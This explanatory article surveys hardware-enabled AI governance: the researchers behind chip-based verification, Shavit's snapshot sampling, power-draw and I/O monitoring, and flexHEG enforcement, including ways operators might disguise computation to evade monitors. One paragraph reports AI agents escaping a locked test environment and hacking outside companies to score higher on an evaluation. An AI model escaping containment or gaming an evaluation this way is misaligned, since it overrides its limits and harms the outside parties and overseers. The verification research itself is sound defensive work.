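# The Researchers Behind Hardware-Enabled AI Governance and Their Proposals

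## Who the researchers are and what they propose

Hardware-enabled AI governance means using the chips that run artificial intelligence to check or limit how people use it. A chip might keep a record that an inspector can test later, block a computation that breaks an agreed rule, or stop working if it reaches the wrong owner. Governments already restrict who may buy such chips, and these proposals would also build controls into the chips themselves. Several of the best-known designs come from seven researchers: Yonadav Shavit, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann, David "davidad" Dalrymple, Gabriel Kulp and Aidan O'Gara.

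### Why chips

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside a neural network, until the network does well on a large body of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so many that developers use specialised processors called AI accelerators or AI chips. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres are the standard example. Researchers call the computing power that goes into AI "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

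In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for controlling AI through its hardware. Their argument starts from scaling. A network's performance improves along a power law as developers add compute, data and weights, so developers who want a more capable model buy more chips. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade, or about a millionfold in total. A frontier developer might train on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

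Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it abroad, but a chip is in one place, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Very few companies can make these chips. O'Gara and colleagues point to Nvidia, which designs them, TSMC, which fabricates them, and ASML, which supplies manufacturing equipment. Most of the companies in this supply chain are in countries allied with the United States. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres were less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a rule for them would not affect nearly all other computing.

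One can also measure how much computing the chips do. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed the software achieves, and the running time. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second at the precision common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them pass 10²⁶ FLOPs after about 29 days. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

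Chipmakers might accept these mechanisms partly to sell more chips. The US restricts exports of AI chips, and smugglers have diverted them on a large scale. O'Gara and colleagues reason that regulators would have less need to block sales if they could see where chips are and what they do. The researchers admit that officials might want extremely high confidence before lifting existing controls, and think it more feasible to prevent new controls on third countries. A mechanism in the chip could also help Nvidia enforce its terms of service by stopping buyers from linking large numbers of its gaming chips to train AI, as some have done.

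The argument fits a handful of very large developers but not start-ups and universities, which O'Gara and colleagues want governments to leave alone. They also concede that a careless design would give governments a surveillance tool and put trade secrets at risk. The concentration that makes chips easy for the US government to control also gives the Chinese government strong reason to distrust whatever an American company builds into them.

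### Checking, guaranteeing and restricting

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature of an AI chip, or an attachment to one, that reports on the chip's use or restricts it. O'Gara and colleagues also include network cards and switches, because chips need fast links to train a large model together. Some HEMs could be added without new hardware by updating firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. A manufacturer can restrict a device to firmware with the manufacturer's signature. Another common component is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its configuration or activity.

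The designs have three different aims, and it is easy to talk past people by mixing them up.

One proposal is to verify past use. A party that has promised to keep a rule, the Prover, has to convince a party that doubts it, the Verifier, ideally without giving away its model. A hash, which is a short fingerprint of data that commits the owner to the data without revealing it, helps with this. If the Prover hands over a hash today and the data next month, the Verifier can tell whether the data changed in between. Verification makes violations harder to hide but doesn't prevent them.

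Guaranteeing future use is more ambitious, because the hardware has to block forbidden computations as they come up. The main design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It pairs a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks that it follows agreed rules, with a secure enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the chip in response. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) argue that prevention could matter most if AI becomes so powerful that the world could not recover from a single violation, or that nobody could punish the violator. In either case, detecting a violation afterwards would do little good. The drawback is that everyone, including the chip's owner, has to trust the device.

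The remaining aim is to restrict who can use a chip, or how many chips they can combine, regardless of what the chips compute. Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows down unless it regularly receives a signed licence, which it can do without an internet connection. A fixed set limits networking by letting a chip work at full speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. Location verification checks where a chip is, for example by measuring how long signals take to reach it. On its own, this only informs a regulator, but combined with a licence it could shut down a chip found in a prohibited country.

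### The seven researchers

The earliest of these designs is Yonadav Shavit's. In 2023, while at Harvard, he published *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which argued that chips could occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory for inspectors to compare with the developer's own record of the training run. He had worked at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, before his doctorate, and his thesis dealt with verifying claims about large-scale training. He later joined OpenAI, one of the companies such a scheme would inspect. According to *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he was on OpenAI's national security policy team in December 2025. The profile says he had led the company's dealings with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, and helped write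 the updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. An undated event notice from the SNF Paideia Program, *Fire PIT Chat with Yo Shavit, Frontier AI Safety Policy Lead, OpenAI*, gives him a more senior-sounding title. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the Age of AI* also lists him in its acknowledgements, without a role.

James Petrie wrote his doctorate in applied mathematics at the University of Waterloo on decentralised contact tracing, and the approach behind it later reached close to 100 million people, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *James Petrie*. His current work on chips poses a similar problem, which is how to let people learn a single fact, such as exposure to a virus, without a central authority that collects everything else. He has also been a firmware engineer at Intel and a visiting fellow at the Centre for the Governance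 of AI (GovAI). As of August 2026 he was Compute Security and Governance Lead at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, according to its page *James Petrie*. Some of his current projects look for hardware that rivals can both trust, and others look for protocols that work when each side trusts only its own hardware. He is also designing off-switches for accelerators.

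Onni Aarne has worked on compute policy since 2022, first at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and later at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. He was research lead there in June 2026, according to IAPS's *Compute Policy*, and still held the post in August. He co-wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) for the Center for a New American Security. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), he argued that a data centre should be able to prove to outsiders how its operators have configured it and what it is running. He proposed linking the attestations of individual components with tamper-evident cameras and logs of who entered the building. According to MATS, his recent work also covers AI integrity and the risk of extreme concentrations of power, and includes a new workstream at IAPS on institutional resilience.

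Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple were both at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, when they published the flexHEG interim report with Petrie and Aarne in August 2024. Arms control agreements between states have long tended to lack a third party that all sides trust to check compliance, and the four want the chip to fill that role. The whole design would be open source so that every side could audit it, and the rules on the chip would change only when a set number of authorised parties had signed the update. They also intend this to address the distrust that an American-made control would meet abroad. They were confident that some version was feasible, but much less sure how secure it could be at an acceptable cost.

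Gabriel Kulp works closest to the hardware. He led a 2024 RAND paper on whether built-in limits could exempt some chips from export controls, while affiliated with RAND, the American research organisation, and Oregon State University. In December 2025, according to MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, he was a fellow at RAND, studying how to secure the most sensitive AI data centres against the most sophisticated attackers and starting to build prototypes. By September 2026 he had a new affiliation, Intelligence Security Laboratories, which is listed in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp assume that a chip's operator can forge whatever the chip's software reports, so they clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia GPU and inferred from the current whether it was training a model.

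Aidan O'Gara is a doctoral candidate in engineering science at Oxford whose contribution is more an overview of the field than a device design. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, as of August 2026, describes his latest work as a research agenda for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). He previously studied deception by language models, AI tools for biology and loopholes in US export controls, at the Center for AI Safety, Epoch and GovAI. He has also worked at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, though his Oxford profile doesn't mention it. He and his co-authors argue that nobody can yet know which controls governments will want, and that hardware takes years to change. They conclude that researchers should build a set of tools now and let others decide whether to use them.

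### Who works with whom, and who pays

Petrie has co-written papers with most of these people. He and Aarne wrote the overview of the flexHEG series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), with Ammann and Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers treaties. Petrie also wrote a paper with Kulp and O'Gara that grew out of a workshop in August 2024, the same month as the interim report.

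Some of the researchers are also connected through Oxford. Petrie and O'Gara are both affiliates of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Robert Trager, one of O'Gara's supervisors, and Aarne both co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the political feasibility of an agreement on AI can hinge on whether states can verify it. Shavit is less closely connected, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite his 2023 paper in their opening sentence. Because of these ties, agreement between several of these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of papers by unconnected researchers.

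The funding is part public and part philanthropic. ARIA commissioned the three-part flexHEG series, but it was hardly independent of the project, since Ammann and Dalrymple had been at ARIA the summer before. Donors fund much of the research at RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, though this does not show who paid for any particular paper by Kulp. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge support for the power measurements from Pivotal Research, which is Gargiulo's institution. The company Amodo Design provided the GPU.

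The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has proposed that CAISI and industry jointly lead a consortium to prototype and deploy verification technology. The consortium would coordinate hardware testbeds and run prize competitions with philanthropic money.

### Why demand grew in 2026

For most of this time, the group's designs did not yet have a customer. Petrie and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that AI was not yet powerful enough to require strong international governance, though it might be in a few years.

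On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and long a proponent of faster development, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said society might need a slower pace to adapt.

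A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy carries 1,171 signatures, but Nolan (2026) reported a higher number the day after the letter was published, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Because "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026)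 went beyond asking for the tools and called for a slowdown.

The letter doesn't mention chips, and some signatories may have had quite different tools in mind. But they say that nobody will slow down without assurance that the others are doing the same. O'Gara and colleagues give this problem as a reason for verification, and flexHEG's designers hope to solve it without a trusted third party. The timing is awkward because in 2024 Petrie and colleagues expected flexHEG's research and development to take several years, and they urged that it begin as soon as possible.

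## How Shavit and Kulp would check what chips have computed

Shavit's scheme of weight snapshots works like a financial audit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a Prover that would break a rule only if it could still appear compliant, and that might have help from a state hacking agency. The rule could cap training compute, ban certain training data, or limit how well a model may score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

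### Snapshots, transcripts and inspectors

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards and put one on each chip. Because every training step updates the shards, a chip always holds a piece of the current model. Shavit would have the firmware interrupt the chip at random moments, copy the shard to the Prover's storage and compute a hash of the copy. The timing must be random because a Prover that knew the schedule could put other weights in memory beforehand. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The chip must also refuse unsigned firmware, and the manufacturer must sign only versions that take these snapshots. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate this kind of logging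 as medium in feasibility and give it a timescale of one to five years.

An inspector can learn almost nothing from one shard alone. The Prover therefore keeps a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). For every snapshot on an inspected chip, the Prover must provide the transcript of the run that produced it. Small runs need transcripts too, because without one nobody can tell whether a shard came from a small run or a large one.

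No company would hand such a record to a rival government, so Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both parties trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real data into the cluster, which checks the data against the hashes, repeats selected segments of the training and compares the result with the chip's snapshot. The cluster outputs a pass or a fail. It can then test whether the model complies with the rule, for instance by running an agreed benchmark. The Verifier never sees the weights or the data. Shavit admits that it may be quite hard to maintain clusters that match every Prover's hardware.

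All of this fails if the Prover has chips that nobody knows about, so Shavit wants a group of governments to keep a registry of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, and he thinks inspectors could count their output. Inspectors would draw chips at random from the registry and visit them or have them shipped to a neutral site. They would check the serial number, read the hashes and look for tampering, which is essential because hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

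### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors succeed if they draw at least one chip that took part in the forbidden run and holds a snapshot from it. A run of H operations over T days needs H/(aT) chips, so a random chip from a stock of C belongs to the run with probability H/(aTC). Snapshots arrive at random at a rate of f a day, which gives a chip a probability of 1 − e^(−f·Tm) of holding at least one after Tm days. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a single draw succeeds. Shavit then asks how many draws bring the chance of missing every time down to 1 − p:

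s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm/T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of detection that the Verifier wants.
- H is the size of run, in FLOPs, above which the rule applies.
- a is the number of FLOPs one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the training run in days.
- C is the number of chips in the stock.
- f is the expected number of snapshots per chip per day.
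- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.

The last factor, Tm/T, is there because a run that lasts for several monitoring periods gives inspectors several chances to find it.

Shavit gives an example that covers the whole world. He assumes C = 10⁷ chips, more than five times the global stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100, so that a = 3×10¹⁵ × 86,400, or about 2.6×10²⁰ FLOPs a day. The run needs H = 9.9×10²⁴ FLOPs, the amount projected for a 280-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. With T = Tm = 30 days, it occupies about 1,270 chips, or one in 7,900. At f = 0.1, about 95 per cent of those chips hold a snapshot. For p = 0.9, inspectors need to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that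 states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs is much easier to find. It occupies about 12,900 of the same chips, so the Verifier needs to sample only about 1,900 chips a month, or 22,900 a year, which takes 23 inspectors. But snapshots from before the run passes H prove nothing, so Shavit guarantees the stated probability only for runs that reach 2H. To have the same chance of catching a run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOPs, the Verifier has to set H at 5 × 10²⁵ and needs about 46 inspectors.

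For runs this small relative to the stock, the sample grows almost in proportion to aC/H, so inspectors must check more chips when the forbidden run uses a smaller share of the world's computing. With 100 million chips instead of ten million, the 10²⁶ run would again need about 230 inspectors. Better algorithms have a similar effect because they let a developer reach the same capability with a smaller H. Shavit concedes this and expects the scheme to work best for runs near the frontier. Spreading a run over more time and fewer chips lowers the probability of detecting a Prover by less than 5 per cent.

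### The missing proof

Checking that a transcript is genuine is harder than the sampling. Nobody yet knows how to do it without repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original. Even a run repeated honestly diverges from the original, because tiny numerical differences in the hardware add up.

Shavit starts from proof of learning, a 2021 method for showing that a developer really trained a model it claims to own. The Verifier picks pairs of checkpoints k steps apart, retrains from the first with the recorded data, and accepts the segment if the result W′ is close enough to the recorded checkpoint W:

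‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for hardware noise. This method is meant to stop a thief who has the finished model but less computing power than its developer. In an arms-control setting, the suspect is the developer, which knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power to produce a false one than the original run required.

In the harder problem, which Shavit calls "proof of training transcript," the Prover must show that its transcript is the original one, or very close to it in both data and settings. He calls a protocol "J-efficient" if the Verifier can run it in time J, and "F-hard" if any forgery made in less than time F has at most a small probability of passing. He had no such protocol in 2023, and other researchers had already published attacks on the original proof of learning.

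Forgery matters because only the transcript shows whether the training behind a snapshot followed the rule. A Prover might claim that a snapshot contains untrained starting weights, or report one long run as several short ones, each below the threshold. Shavit would prevent the second by requiring every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed.

He would also make the Prover commit to its data and settings before training begins, by having the chip log a hash of them. The Prover cannot yet know what weights the training will produce or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it cannot invent data and settings to match them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud turned this into a procedure in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They derive a random seed from hashes of the entire dataset and use it to set both the starting weights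 and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the dataset produces a completely different order, so if the Prover later swaps in a more innocent dataset, the checkpoints will no longer match.

Choi and colleagues test the fit by using the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. Each checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on data from the segment immediately before it. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, this exposed spliced runs and invented checkpoints. The new tests used 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training, not counting any segments the Verifier also retrains. They could still miss modest amounts of undeclared data in a few segments, or small changes to the weights. Choi and colleagues call the tests an opening proposal and say they have not proved them robust.

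Later work has mostly tried to reduce the resources needed for the checks. If a Prover fabricated a fraction q of its segments and the Verifier repeats k of them at random, the fabrication goes undetected with a probability of about (1 − q)^k. *SciCheck* (2026) gives 29 as the number of repeats needed to catch 95 per cent of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated. With only ten repeats, 22 of 45 such runs of a small image-recognition network passed (49 per cent, compared with a predicted 35 per cent), nearly all because the random draws missed the fabricated segments. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional repetition. They tested the method on language models of up to 2 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. For routine training of large models, *OVIG* (2026) still lists exact repetition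 as difficult to deploy and cryptographic proofs as too resource-intensive.

### What if the danger is not in one large run?

Shavit acknowledges several gaps in his scheme. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them. The scheme does not cover small training runs on consumer hardware. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy its weights undetectably and run them on ordinary gaming chips. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from AI work. Some chips would therefore need exemptions, so the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover agrees to have monitored. This last gap looks the most damaging, because a determined cheat would use the exempt chips.

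The scheme also assumes that the most dangerous models come from very large training runs. Developers now train leading models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The chips still hold weights, so snapshots still work and the sampling formula still applies. But the proof is harder to produce, because the model generates its training data as it goes and the Prover cannot commit to data that does not exist yet. Shavit saw no obvious way round this, and Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed detecting data and code designed to fool partial repetition as an open research problem.

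A cap on training compute does not limit the compute that a company later spends on running the model, known as inference, so Baker and colleagues extend verification to large-scale deployment. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report that many inference systems already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does this for a frontier model with supposedly little loss of speed. With such systems, an inspector could repeat a declared piece of inference and expect an exact match.

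Spreading training over many sites does little by itself to weaken the scheme, because the formula contains no term for location. A run split between five data centres needs just as many chips as a run in one. Distributed training becomes a problem if the chips are not in the registry. Shavit thought training on consumer chips was possible but slow and expensive, since an H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second and a top gaming card does so at 64. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres and large decentralised collections of chips as a separate verification task, which Cankaya and colleagues leave out of their design.

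### Measuring from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues draw on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification. One layer uses security features inside the chip, as Shavit does. Two more use devices attached outside it, one with taps that intercept network traffic and the other with sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, but governments could set up the human layers with relatively little preparation.

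External sensors are appealing because a Verifier can add them to existing chips. For their power study, Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings on a single Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. Guessing the most common class every time would have scored 55 per cent. Training is recognisable mainly by a brief dip in power draw at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights.

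Gargiulo and Kulp then took the operator's role and disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models they list. They tested the detector on each disguise after developing it with only the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, which hid small updates in a long stream of inference. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. They acknowledge that they tested only one GPU and a short list of disguises. A real deployment would also need physical access to the site and probably continuous monitoring.

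Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method. The Verifier records the current while the chip does permitted work, then raises an alarm at anything that looks different, so building the detector requires no examples of cheating. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, this check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for more than 8 of those hours, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is still very uncertain.

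The monitor's accuracy depends on the reference recordings. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the alarm usually goes off constantly and they notice. But if the operator slips even a little training into the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings and occasionally test the monitor with known training. He used a single model with 168 million parameters, and a company serving many models would have far more to declare. He also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own data. One labelled all the legitimate prompt-reading work as training, and the other missed one hidden run completely, so the 97 per cent figure may not carry over to a new setting.

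A chip's electrical current shows what kind of work it is doing much better than how much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest hidden computation that a power meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format. On an Nvidia A100, this fraction was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed one because hidden work may use a less demanding format. A schedule they built to cheat the meter hid at least 0.41. Power is a poor measure of the amount of work because the energy per operation varies too much, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules within the same 16-bit format. Extra information, such as that gained by repeating the declared work under observed conditions, reduced the fraction that the meter could not rule out to 0.059 in the most restricted case. A power meter is therefore far more useful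 alongside something like Shavit's repetition of segments than on its own.

The same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, have also studied how to detect training from the power use of a whole datacentre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for detecting the regular rhythm of many chips training in step. On simulated power data, the method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. The method is not aimed at training that does not keep the chips in step.

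### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya and colleagues would instead monitor the data entering and leaving a cluster. Their June 2026 design puts a gateway on every link between the cluster and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the data. The Verifier later picks hashes at random, and the Prover must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work produces it. If a Prover misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of detecting it.

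The gateway contains no processor that both sides must trust. Proving to a rival state that a chip has no hidden flaw is extremely hard, since one could have been planted during manufacture. Instead, each side supplies its own devices and watches the other's through passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light and contain no logic. The Prover sees every hash on its way to the Verifier and can confirm that nothing else goes with it. The gateway also overwrites spare fields in the network traffic and releases packets on a fixed schedule, to remove places where an operator could hide a message. When it needs random numbers, both sides commit to a value before either reveals one, and the device combines the two.

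Model outputs are harder to police. Running the same inference twice can give slightly different results, and the checks have to tolerate this, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token (a word or part of a word). Across 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, with every GPU fully busy and the operator in control of all the output, and exactly repeatable inference would greatly reduce the leak.

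Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret computation out of the cluster, but it would not prevent the computation itself. Inspectors would still have to rule out hidden radios and other ways of getting data out. Another unsolved problem is how to assure each side that the secure facility will check the data honestly and leak none of it. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that similar taps on the facility's own links might let the two sides use its chips without trusting them.

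## How flexHEG would enforce agreed rules on the chip

FlexHEG would put a second processor beside the AI chip, and this processor could stop a forbidden computation from running. By contrast, Shavit's inspectors arrive after a computation has finished, and a power sensor can only raise an alarm.

Dalrymple originated the concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, set two conditions for it. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently destroying the chip, and governments should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

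The memo describes four layers:

- A secure processor decides whether a computation complies with the rules.
- A set of inputs gives it the facts it needs, such as the chip's instructions, a protected clock and messages from other secure processors.
- Sensors detect tampering and trigger permanent self-destruction, for instance with nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to ruin the chip.
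- An independent power source keeps all this running when someone pulls the plug. In one version the power holds the nanothermite back, so cutting it sets the nanothermite off.

If every chip enforced the rules by itself, governments would not need the central registry of chips and the human inspectors that Shavit's scheme requires. But by April 2025 the designers had given up much of this plan, at least for early versions. Dalrymple's vision required bug-free software and a casing that nobody could breach, and Petrie and colleagues concluded that no one could justify that much trust in a technology before it had been widely used. The designers therefore brought back occasional inspections and a registry of owners and locations. They also made enforcement optional, so a flexHEG device might only verify claims.

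### Detecting tampering and responding to it

In the 2025 design, the guarantee processor reads the data and instructions that pass between the AI chip and the outside world, along with some of the chip's internal state. It checks these against the rules and can sign a certificate stating, for example, that a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOPs to train. The underlying data never leave the device. If the parties have chosen enforcement, the processor can also block the computation. It is smaller and simpler than an accelerator, so its makers could publish the design without exposing trade secrets.

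None of this works if the owner can open the chip's enclosure and cut a wire. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, argue that how strong the enclosure should be depends on whether it supports a claim about the past or a promise about the future. Tamper evidence is enough for claims about the past, because a cheater who wants to look compliant is exposed once an inspector finds a broken seal, and damage to thousands of chips is hard to hide. Promises about the future need more protection, because a state willing to break a treaty openly doesn't care who sees the broken seals. For these promises, the enclosure must disable the chip before the owner can reach the guarantee processor or its secret keys.

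Seals and cameras of the kind used to monitor nuclear material could provide tamper evidence within one to three years. A tamper response is harder to build. Engineers could embed a conductive mesh in the walls. Drilling through the mesh would change its electrical properties, and battery-powered sensors would then set off the response. Charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing boards, could burn out the circuits with a surge of voltage. Another method uses millions of tiny one-way switches inside the chip, which have to be part of its design from the start.

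The box also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, so air or liquid must pass through walls that are supposed to keep tools out. Because the box must stay shut, operators can't replace broken parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare accelerators inside the box.

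Four devices on the market hold the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for protecting cryptographic hardware, and nobody has publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still think nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, which would leave those enclosures far short of the memo's first condition. They can't estimate the cost per device. A state that wants to escape a cap on training would have to break thousands of chips, while a spy after a model's weights may need to break only one. An enclosure that is too weak to protect secrets could therefore still be good enough for a treaty.

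### The interlock

An owner might feed the guarantee processor false readings without tampering with the box. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. The interlock can monitor or stop anything on that path. Its designers don't need to know how the accelerator works internally, which helps because manufacturers keep that secret.

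The safest place for the enforcement hardware is inside the main chip, but putting it there requires the manufacturer's help and years of work. Petrie and Aarne would start with the network card, which links each accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Operators can replace this card with another company's product, and modern cards already contain processors and encryption hardware. Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary in its cloud.

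Not all data passes through the network card, though. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 accelerators exchange data over separate NVLink connections, and the network cards handle traffic to other racks. A card can also read an accelerator's memory directly, but a sophisticated operator may be able to falsify those readings.

Guarantee processors would encrypt the traffic between them. Each one generates a key for its outgoing data and gives it only to approved recipients. This shows which chips are working together, and can also limit the size of a cluster, much as a fixed set does. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100, which performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations a second, by assuming 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte:

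share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, between nearby accelerators | 900 | about 3 per cent |
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 | about 11 per cent |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 | about 0.5 per cent |

*Part II* misprints the PCIe input as 3,000, but its result matches an input of 128. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be tolerable in normal times, 5 per cent if regulations demand it, and 20 per cent if leaders are fully committed. If these shares translate directly into cost, a company might willingly encrypt its PCIe traffic, but encrypting memory would require a political decision. Dedicated encryption hardware could lower the figures.

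The traffic is easier to read than to interpret, because one accelerator viewed on its own just seems to be multiplying matrices. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare each operation as the chip performs it, and that the guarantee processor recompute a random sample to catch false declarations. The linked declarations form a compute graph, a record of how each block of data came from earlier ones. Each accelerator would add about 10 kilobytes a second to the graph, so a cluster of 100,000 would add about a gigabyte a second, too much for each device to keep its own copy. The devices would have to divide the checking among themselves in a way that depends on the rule.

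### Counting FLOPs across a cluster

A cap on total training compute needs a much shorter record, but operations can be counted twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If the first accelerator adds its own 2,000 again, it gets 5,000, although the two have performed only 3,000.

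Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each interlock keep a separate count for every source:

1. The accelerator is switched off and on again to clear its memory, and its interlock takes a new identity with a count of zero.
2. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its entire log.
3. The receiving interlock adds any sources it doesn't yet have. For those it does have, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

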